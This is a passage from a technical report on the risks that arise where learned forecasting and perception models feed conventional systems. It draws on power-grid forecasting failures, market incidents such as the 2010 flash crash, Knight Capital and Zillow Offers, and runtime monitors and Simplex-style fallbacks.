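In December 2022, a severe cold front hit much of the United States just before Christmas. According to figures presented by Sotkiewicz, a PJM forecast made early on 23 December put demand at 8 a.m. the next day at 119,745 MW, which was 8.62 percent too low. The error was roughly 11,000 MW. PJM (2023) called the holiday weekend's demand an extreme outlier in size and timing compared with the previous ten years. Few examples in that history could have prepared a forecaster, human or software, for such cold on Christmas Eve.

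The generating capacity lost to the cold was much larger than the forecast error, so the forecast was not the main problem. An accurate forecast would not have repaired frozen plants, though it might have given operators more time to prepare.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had a different problem in the same storm. Itron, whose software forecasts about 65 percent of peak demand across nine North American grid operators, had improved its product for extreme weather. ERCOT had not had time to test the changes thoroughly, so it relied on other forecasts, Itron's forecasting director told S&P Global. The models in ERCOT's backup system could use only one weather provider, and its errors were higher. It was reasonable for ERCOT not to use software it had not thoroughly tested, but the switch shows that a backup can be weakest in the conditions that make it necessary.

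Itron's market share creates another possible weakness. Neighbouring grids often plan to import power from each other in an emergency. If their forecasters miss the same thing, both grids can run short of power on the same morning.

Forecast accuracy was mixed in later storms. PJM kept its forecast error within its 3 percent threshold during a cold spell in January 2024 and exported power to its neighbours, according to its *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024). In the last week of January 2026, after another major storm, PJM's day-ahead error averaged 3.89 percent, while Enverus reported 1.83 percent for its own forecasts. Enverus sells forecasts and chose the comparison. Even if the figures are right, they are five-day averages, the kind of statistic that made the reserve rule in the example go wrong.

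#### Automated balancing in the Nordic countries

The Nordic balancing software has had problems, but the published notices attribute them to conventional causes. On 9 March 2025, five days after the launch, the software optimised correctly but used too low a figure for the transmission capacity between parts of Sweden and Denmark. It activated more bids than necessary and set a price of minus 10,000 euros per megawatt-hour, according to Svenska kraftnät's *Incorrect price in the mFRR Energy Activation Market on March 9th*.

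People still correct some of the automated bid selections. Finland's grid operator declined to activate every selected bid more often than it had expected, because some no longer suited conditions on the grid. It had to change its pricing rule to allow for this, according to Fingrid's *Change to the price determination principle in the mFRR energy market* (2025). This is good evidence that an operator can override an automated stage in practice, at least when there are minutes to spare.

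Finland also had a silent failure on 29 March 2026, when a communication fault kept it from receiving any signal from the shared frequency-restoration system all day, according to Fingrid's *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* (2026). The visible symptom was unusually low use of reserve, which could also occur on a Sunday when the grid needed little balancing.

#### What a useful report would contain

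To identify a learned component's role in a shortage, an investigator would need records that public accounts rarely include: the forecast available when operators chose which plants to run and how much reserve to hold, its reported uncertainty, the model version that produced it, and any changes staff made by hand. Replaying the event with the older forecaster would then show whether the learned one had made the shortage worse.

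To record near misses, an operator could publish every day on which the forecast error exceeded the reserve held for it, even if imports or mild weather elsewhere prevented a blackout. In the example, the first such day would probably come within a year of the reserve cut, while the first blackout might come much later.

### Where operators use learned tools now

ERCOT uses learned models to forecast how much energy Texas's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The forecasts range from two hours to a week ahead and update every hour. One version averages seven models, and a neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces errors specific to individual models, but it offers little protection against an event missing from the historical data they all learned from.

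These forecasts go to an analysis tool that ERCOT's staff use to examine problems in the market. Because staff can compare the forecasts with other information, this is a lower-risk place to start than a direct link to dispatch.

ERCOT is also developing a learned tool to check the data that enters its dispatch software. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies came from wrong inputs, and that its existing rule-based checks could leave some undetected for over six months. Because the tool checks the software's inputs rather than supplying them, a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. ERCOT also envisions later using learned models to speed up the calculations that keep power flows within safe limits, where their results would affect grid control much more directly.

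PJM has been cautious too. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that AI has enormous potential but that operators will not realise that potential quickly.

The widest survey is *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by Marot, Bessa and colleagues for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. In late 2022 and early 2023, they surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators. They then examined five uses in detail: forecasting renewable energy, assessing grid stability, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images and relieving congested lines. Alarm management deserves particular care because a learned filter that hid one important alarm among hundreds of trivial ones would leave operators falsely reassured by the lack of an alarm, as FirstEnergy's operators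 were in 2003.

### What the guidance asks for at the boundary

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid. One of them, TOP-010, addresses both failures of 2003. It requires operators to have a monitor that notifies them when the alarm software fails, and a procedure for judging the quality of real-time data and showing that quality to staff. These requirements are not specific to AI, but a learned component that supplied real-time data would need the same treatment. However, a check on live measurements would not reveal that a day-ahead demand forecast was about to fail.

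NERC's security standards also affect where a learned model can run. ERCOT notes that the standards' definitions may need revision before protected grid equipment can use cloud computing, which many learned models rely on. An operator could run the model outside that equipment and send only its output to the control system, but the added network connection can fail or deliver stale data.

CIGRE focuses on people. Marot and colleagues warn that when human oversight is reduced, operators can understand less about how AI-driven results affect the grid. They want everyone involved to know how mature these tools are, what they require and what risks they bring. This advice is sensible, but it does not specify what a reserve calculation should accept from a forecaster.

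The most specific advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other agencies on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those in power stations and water works. At the boundary between AI and these systems, the guidance asks operators to:

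- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for doing so when the AI's output becomes too poor;
- test whether the AI responds quickly enough and works with the existing equipment;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved;
- record its inputs and outputs, and list both the AI components and the other components that rely on them.

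The list of dependent components would help with the undeclared consumers that Google's engineers described, because an operator could use it to warn the reserve planners before changing the forecaster. The records would give investigators much of the evidence they now lack.

CISA's guidance is firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before anyone notices, so CISA suggests safety limits and independent sensors that bring a person in earlier. Operators must also practise working without the AI, or they may lose the skills they need to return to manual control.

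All of this is voluntary, and CISA leaves the thresholds to each operator. The choice of statistic matters as much as the threshold's value. If the operator in the example stopped using the learned forecaster whenever its average error rose above the old forecaster's 399 MW, the learned forecaster would pass comfortably every month until the first unusual day. A threshold based on the largest recent errors would be better, but it would still react only after the first large error. To act sooner, the operator would have to check whether tomorrow's weather resembles anything in the training data, and increase the reserve if it does not.

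## Finance: model outputs that trigger automatic orders and purchases

A trading model's output can change the prices that the model reads next, whereas a demand forecast hardly changes how much electricity people use. If the trading model predicts a fall, other software sells, the sale pushes the price down, and the lower price goes back into the model. The selling software therefore influences the predictions it receives, which makes a hidden assumption at the handoff harder to detect.

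### From signal to exchange

In automated trading, a model turns market data or news into a signal, such as a forecast that a share will lose 1 percent in the next minute. Strategy software turns the signal into an order for a number of shares. If the order is large, an execution algorithm splits it into small pieces and spreads them over time, so that the firm's own trading does not move the price against it. A router sends each piece to an exchange, which matches it with another trader's order and publishes the trade. The published trade then enters the data that every firm's models receive. The model that produces the signal may be trained on data, while the later stages often follow written rules.

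Suppose a model has learned that a share that has just fallen tends to keep falling. For every 1 percent that the price fell in the last minute, the firm's software sells 6,000 shares. On an ordinary day, selling 10,000 shares pushes the price down by 1 percent, so the sale causes a further fall of 0.6 percent. That fall triggers a smaller sale, and so on. If each fall is $g$ times the one before, an initial fall of $r$ grows to

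$$r+gr+g^2r+\dots=\frac{r}{1-g}\qquad (g<1)$$

With $g=0.6$, a fall of 1 percent grows to 2.5 percent and stops. If half the buyers withdraw, selling 5,000 shares is enough to lower the price by 1 percent. $g$ then rises to 1.2, and each fall is larger than the last.

| Minute | Fall with the usual buyers | Fall with half the buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.60% | 1.20% |
| 2 | 0.36% | 1.44% |
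| 3 | 0.22% | 1.73% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.07% |
| Total | 2.3% | 7.4% |

The model and the selling rule are the same in both columns, but the rule's effect depends on the number of buyers, which is not one of its inputs. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the model correctly predicts a further fall every minute. In a real market, bargain hunters would eventually start buying, but perhaps not for several minutes.

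### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the joint report on the crash by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

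At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

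High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts the algorithm sold. They rarely hold more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts, so they soon began to sell as well. In the four minutes from 2:41, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts and the price fell by about 3 percent. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

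Its rule treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. By 2:45 this assumption was badly wrong, because the high-frequency traders were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

If each contract the algorithm sells changes hands five times within the next minute, selling 1,000 contracts would add 5,000 to the trading volume, and the algorithm would sell 450 more under its 9 percent rule. Those 450 would lead it to sell about 200 more. Each round would be smaller than the last, but together they would raise total sales by about 80 percent without any new long-term buyers.

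At 2:45:28, with less than 1 percent of the morning's buy orders left, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

A separate crisis occurred in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy used software that paused trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check the data for errors. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed the buyers. Some market orders to sell were then filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent away from earlier prices, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

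Some dispute that the big sale caused the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume. Themis Trading, a brokerage, quotes a later paper by Albert Menkveld, who had the seller's data and found that its trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause. The regulators' figures partly support this view, since the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the remaining 40,000 or so while prices were recovering. An indirect effect is still plausible, because the early sales may have used up buyers and left too few later.

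The crash is a conventional precedent. People wrote the 9 percent rule by hand, and it did exactly what they had specified.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

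Knight's router took each customer's "parent" order and sent "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once done this for some orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

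In 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors' orders. Knight's developers reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. They intended to replace the old code so that "yes" would activate the new function instead. But a technician failed to copy the new software to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

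When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not send that information to the router. Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and produced over 4 million trades. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

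Knight's first attempts at a repair included removing the new software from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

An automated system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

In Knight, another conventional precedent, the flag was valid at both ends of the handoff but meant different things in the sending and receiving systems. A similar fault could easily occur with a learned component, since retraining can change what a model's score means without anyone noticing. Testing the sender alone, or the old server's handling of the flag alone, might have missed the mismatch.

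### False headlines and programs that read text

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share indexes fell by about 1 percent within minutes, according to KQED, which cites a Reuters estimate that the drop erased $136.5 billion from the S&P 500's value. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered.

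Trading firms already had programs that read news. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) explains that services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters tagged individual words and gave each a sentiment score. They supplied the results to trading algorithms, which added up the scores. A sentence containing "bombing", "White House" and "injured" would presumably get a very negative score. A program like this may contain no learned component, because people can write the word list and the scores by hand.

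It is disputed whether such a program started the fall. Rogow's *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (2013) states that a keyword-searching program set it off, but also that regulators had not identified the firm running it. Eric Hunsader of the market-data company Nanex told Gandel that high-frequency firms first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most algorithms respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought people had made the first trades and programs following the market had then joined in. The delay is good evidence against a fast news-reading program, but a slower one could have taken 15 seconds. An academic paper, *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, concludes that causal claims are difficult because the event happened so fast and the algorithms are secret.

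If a program did sell because of the tweet, it probably interpreted the words correctly. Its mistake would have been to treat a message from the AP's account as true, and a program that was better at processing English would have made the same mistake. According to Rogow, some traders avoided the crash because their software also checked other sources for confirmation and stopped trading when it found none.

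That safeguard would have worked less well on 7 April 2025. At about 8:30 that morning, an interviewer asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in new tariffs, and Hassett gave a noncommittal answer. According to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025), an account on X with just over 1,100 followers posted at about 10:11 that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. An account with more than 850,000 followers soon repeated the claim.

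A CNBC presenter read the claim aloud at about 10:15. By 10:18, an employee had put it in an on-screen banner, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Reuters published it at 10:20, citing CNBC. At 10:33, CNBC reported that the White House had called it "fake news", according to PolitiFact. The S&P 500 had risen by more than 7 percent and then lost nearly all of that gain, according to Fortune (2025).

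By 10:20 a program that required two established news organizations to agree would have had them, although both reports came from the same rumour.

None of these accounts mentions a trading program. Michigan Public reports a $2.4 trillion swing in market value between 10:08 and 10:18, before the Reuters story, so a program that read only Reuters could not have started it. Traders on the exchange floor were cheering by 10:12, which shows that people reacted too. Programs probably took part, because they do much of the trading on any day, but no public evidence shows which ones read the headline or whether any had learned to do so, and AI's role in both events is unresolved.

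Newer language models can read far more than a list of words, but they do not necessarily trade on each headline. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark published in November, found that reading a bad headline did not make its trading agents sell, and that selling would not have helped. The trades were simulated at daily prices, so the result is little evidence about programs that react within seconds.

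The benchmark also reveals a timing error that firms may make when testing such models. When the researchers matched news to prices by calendar date, shares appeared to do 0.79 percent worse than the market on the day after bad earnings news. But companies often publish earnings in the evening, after the close, and the price has already adjusted by the next morning's opening. A test that starts from the previous close therefore credits the model with a fall that nobody could have traded on. A firm could then connect the model to real orders because of profits it could not have made.

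### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018. It made an offer on each home, bought it if the owner accepted, repaired it and resold it. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

#### The price model and the purchasing process

Zillow's Zestimate model estimated the current value of more than 100 million homes. A buyer who plans to resell needs to know what a home will be worth at resale, and chief executive Rich Barton said the business depended on accurately forecasting prices three to six months ahead (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

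*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit, contains the fullest public description of the process. It summarizes the shareholders' allegations, which the court has not tested at trial. At first, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and other models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow began in some markets to use the Zestimate as an initial offer without the expert's adjustment. A press release called this a sign of confidence in the model and credited advances in machine learning.

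Zillow wanted to make or lose no more than 2 percent on each home. In the second quarter of 2021 it made nearly 6 percent, partly because prices had risen faster than its models predicted. It was also missing its home-buying targets. In June it changed the Zestimate to react more quickly to market trends. This would correct offers that were too low in a rising market, but it could also make the model more dependent on prices continuing to rise.

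#### The losses

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The segment that included its home-buying business lost $422 million before tax that quarter, and Zillow expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

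Barton's explanation was that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices" had far exceeded expectations. The shareholders blame management. They allege that a program called Project Ketchup added "overlays" to the prices that the algorithm and analysts had suggested, to buy more homes. The overlays allegedly raised offers by an average of 4 to 8 percent from about June to August.

If the allegation is true, the overlays could explain a large share of the write-down without any unusual error in the model. Zillow reported revenue of $1.17 billion from selling 3,032 homes, or about $387,000 each, so an overlay of 4 to 8 percent would come to between $15,000 and $31,000 per home. The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. The comparison is rough, because the homes sold and the homes bought were different, and the overlays allegedly covered only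 part of the quarter. The losses Zillow expected on later purchases fit its own explanation better, unless it had already agreed to the prices while the overlays were in place.

Delays made either problem worse, because a forecast for a sale in four months no longer applies if the home waits two more months for a new kitchen. Zillow reported that it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes quickly enough. The shareholders allege that it had pushed down contractors' pay until some refused jobs.

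A further cause could have operated even with an unbiased model. Suppose a model prices half of all homes 5 percent too high and the other half 5 percent too low, so its average error is zero. Owners know their homes well, and accept 60 percent of the high offers but only 20 percent of the low ones. The average error on the homes the company actually buys is

$$\frac{0.6\times 5\%+0.2\times(-5\%)}{0.6+0.2}=2.5\%$$

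The model is right on average, but the company still overpays by more than Zillow's 2 percent margin. A purchasing process can rely on the model's overall accuracy only if owners are as likely to accept offers that are too low as offers that are too high. Nobody has published figures showing how much this contributed at Zillow.

Zillow is a confirmed AI case, because a learned model supplied prices to the purchasing process. It is unsettled whether the model or the overlays caused most of the losses. A judge has set the trial in the shareholders' lawsuit for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

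### Pre-trade checks and circuit breakers

Since 2011, an SEC rule on market access has required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, that have an abnormal price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify the system every year. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

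Knight had such checks, but most of them came before the router, and it was the router that created the bad orders. A check has to come after the last component that can generate or change an order. The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a comparison that would have exposed the fault almost at once.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, so someone had to remember the figure and notice that the position had passed it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

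These checks cover the order but not the reason for it. An order based on a false headline can be normal in size and price and well within the firm's limits. The mutual fund company's 2010 sale was also genuine, and a price or speed limit in its own algorithm would have been more useful than a capital limit.

Circuit breakers pause trading regardless of what caused the price to move. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the SEC approved a trial in which trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price had changed by 10 percent within the previous five minutes. Regulators also began to reconsider the thresholds for the market-wide breakers, which had not triggered during the crash.

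The five-second pause in the E-Mini suggests that even a short stop can help, although prices might have recovered without it. An exchange's pause also has an advantage over the private pauses that firms used that day, because it stops buyers and sellers together. But a circuit breaker does nothing until prices reach its threshold, and the 1 percent fall after the AP tweet would have left most shares far from a 10 percent limit. The market-wide breakers respond only to falls, so they could not have interrupted the rally of April 2025.

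### Bank supervisors' rules on model risk

US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, which is the central problem at a handoff. It advises banks to review a model before using it for a new purpose, keep an inventory of models, and consider how models depend on each other or on the same data. A bank that followed this advice would have a reasonable chance of noticing that a model built to estimate today's house prices was now setting purchase offers.

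The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

Its definition of a model covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, but not software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The definition therefore covers an ordinary learned price forecaster, but probably not the order router that acts on the forecast. A bank could validate the forecaster thoroughly and leave the assumptions about it that are built into the router to a different department with different rules.

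The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the supervisors consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore does not cover a language model that reads headlines for a trading desk, and probably does not cover the models that search banks' software for flaws. Those models' findings reportedly led to the rushed patches behind the November 2026 outages. Banks must decide for themselves how to control such tools. According to KPMG, the supervisors said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

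## Monitors and fallbacks between the model and the older system

Engineers can put a runtime monitor and a fallback at the handoff from a learned component. The monitor is separate from the component, checks inputs or outputs during operation, and can reject them. If it rejects something, the system switches to the fallback, which is a simpler behaviour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this arrangement for learned systems that are too complex to verify completely. Someone still has to verify the monitor and the fallback, but these can be much simpler than the model.

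### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.
3. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the trusted controller takes over.
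4. The untrusted controller gets control back once the system meets a release condition.

Without a release condition, the system can flip rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its machinery.

When a company adds AI to an existing plant, the plant's old control logic may already serve as a trusted controller. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, propose keeping that logic as the fallback. The company must then show that the monitor hands control to the old logic before the system becomes unsafe, that the old logic can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail. If the plant also has an independent safety system, a bad AI output should at worst trigger that system, so the AI mainly threatens reliability.

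The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. If $A$ is the set of allowed states and $\phi(t;x)$ is the state that the trusted controller reaches $t$ seconds after starting from $x$, the recoverable states are

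$$R=\{x : \phi(t;x)\in A \ \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}$$

The monitor must switch whenever the untrusted controller could leave $R$ before the next check.

### A braking example

Suppose the factory cart now has a learned speed controller, and a pallet is standing $d$ metres ahead. The cart is moving at $v$ metres per second and its brakes slow it by $b=2$ m/s². It needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if

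$$v^2\le 2bd$$

The monitor checks every $\tau=0.5$ seconds, and between checks the learned controller could accelerate at up to $a=1$ m/s². The monitor therefore has to brake now if

$$d< v\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Monitor must brake within (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4.69 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.19 |

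At 3 m/s, the half-second between checks more than doubles the distance the cart needs. Timing is a particular problem with neural networks because the hardware that runs them is usually fast on average but sometimes slow. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the monitor and the trusted controller in an isolated part of the computer with predictable timing. The system can then also switch to the trusted controller when the network's output is late.

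### What a monitor can check

The simplest checks limit a value's range and how fast it can change. A range check would have rejected the 75-degree angle-of-attack reading on the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. A related check is whether each component is still sending a regular "heartbeat" signal, which would have exposed the stalled alarm software in Ohio in 2003.

A monitor can also compare each reading with a physical model. If the cart approaches the pallet at 3 m/s and measures the distance ten times a second, each reading should be about 0.3 metres shorter than the last. A reading 2 metres longer than the last is suspect.

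None of these checks would catch a detector that misses the person with the large box entirely. An empty aisle is a plausible reading, so the monitor needs separate evidence. Perception Simplex, a version of the design for self-driving cars, gets it from lidar and a geometric calculation with no learned component. The calculation is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx+b_0$, where $k$ and $b_0$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k=0.01$ and $b_0=0.2$ metres, the guarantee covers a half-metre obstacle up to 30 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² could stop within that distance only if it were travelling at about 17 m/s or less, even with no reaction delay.

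The remaining approach is to detect inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The detector measures how unusual each input is and rejects those beyond a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that detectors should also look for gradual shifts across many inputs, which may mean the model needs retraining. But unusual inputs don't always cause errors, and a model can also fail on an ordinary image.

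### Measured misses and false alarms

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range the network was designed for. The second rejected images whose brightness, colour saturation, complexity or amount of edge detail was extreme. The third compared signals inside the network with those from correct detections.

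The network made an error on 20 percent of 2,212 simulated images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The published figures give these rates:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 77% | 20% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 52% | 39% |

The unusual-image monitor was hardly better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. Together, the three monitors rejected 41 percent of all images and caught 48 percent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many good results are not ready for safety-critical use. Judging the operating-conditions monitor this way is somewhat unfair, since it is meant to keep the network within its design limits whether or not the network makes a mistake.

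Results were different for artificially damaged images. The unusual-image monitor caught every error under random noise, but at the lightest noise level it also rejected nearly every image the network had handled correctly. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 percent of errors.

Training a monitor to predict failures seems to work better than having it look for unusual inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested ways to identify photographs in which an object detector had missed a person. Three standard methods for finding unusual inputs scored 52 to 54 out of 100 on AUC, where guessing scores 50. The paper's own monitor, trained on the detector's successes and failures, scored 92.9. It compares the detector's internal signals with the output of a separately trained image network and raises an alarm when they don't match.

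With a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3 percent without the monitor. The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar types of image, such as sketches, cartoons and bad-weather scenes, where the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for these images too, which contradicts its results. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay this adds.

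Results like these depend heavily on the test. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one detector's improvement would have looked about ten times as large in a pilot test as it did in the stricter main test.

### Correcting the input to an unchanged controller

Most monitors can only accept or reject an output. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, instead replace the output with a more cautious one. Their method leaves the controller unchanged, so it would suit an older system that nobody is allowed to modify.

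Their test system is a simulated car that keeps to its lane and follows the car ahead. Two neural networks use camera images and a depth camera to estimate the gap to that car and the position of the lane. To learn how these estimates go wrong, the researchers drove the simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. They then trained another network to work backwards from an estimate to the true states that might have produced it. This reverses a perception contract, which specifies how far a model's output can be from the truth.

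If the car estimates a gap of 20 metres, the correction network might return possible gaps between 14 and 23 metres. A risk formula then selects the most dangerous one that is still recoverable, here 14 metres, and the controller treats that as the true gap.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if three conditions hold. The controller must be safe when its input is correct, the true state must always be among the possibilities, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last condition is reasonable for the car ahead, since braking that is safe at a gap of 14 metres is also safe at 20. It might not hold if another car were following closely behind, but the experiment's definition of safety doesn't cover that case.

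The experiment combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73 percent. Journeys took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception, so the safety gain did not come from driving much more slowly.

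In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state had at some point fallen outside the predicted possibilities. The correction's success also seems to have depended on the steering controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although the perception networks and the correction were the same. A correction that works with one receiving system may therefore need retesting with another.

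In separate test data, the true state was among the possibilities 91.2 percent of the time. A drive has hundreds of time steps, so almost every drive probably broke the theorem's condition at least once. The recoveries are therefore encouraging experimental results, but they don't prove that the car was safe. They also all happened in simulation, in bad weather that the researchers chose because it was difficult.

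### Fallbacks that fail

A fallback has hidden assumptions too. The cart's monitor relies on the brakes slowing the cart at 2 m/s², but on a wet floor they might manage only 1 m/s². If the cart is moving at 3 m/s when it is 4.69 metres from the pallet, the monitor lets it continue until the next check. In the worst case, the cart then brakes from 3.5 m/s and hits the pallet at about 2.5 m/s, even though the monitor and the brake controller both work as designed.

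Cruise's robotaxi, for example, was designed to pull over for safety after a collision, but this was safe only if nobody was under the car.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), including Sha, are unusually open about such assumptions in *Synergistic Simplex*, which extends Perception Simplex. The new paper's safety guarantee holds only if the brakes and sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it would not have covered the woman crossing the road in Tempe.

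Defenders of Simplex can fairly reply that a simple fallback has few enough assumptions to write down and test. The factory could calculate the switching distance for a wet floor, which at 3 m/s would be 7.75 metres instead of 4.69, but the cart would then brake unnecessarily early on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reduce this early braking, with a system that works out the recoverable states for current conditions and chooses between several fallbacks. The system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

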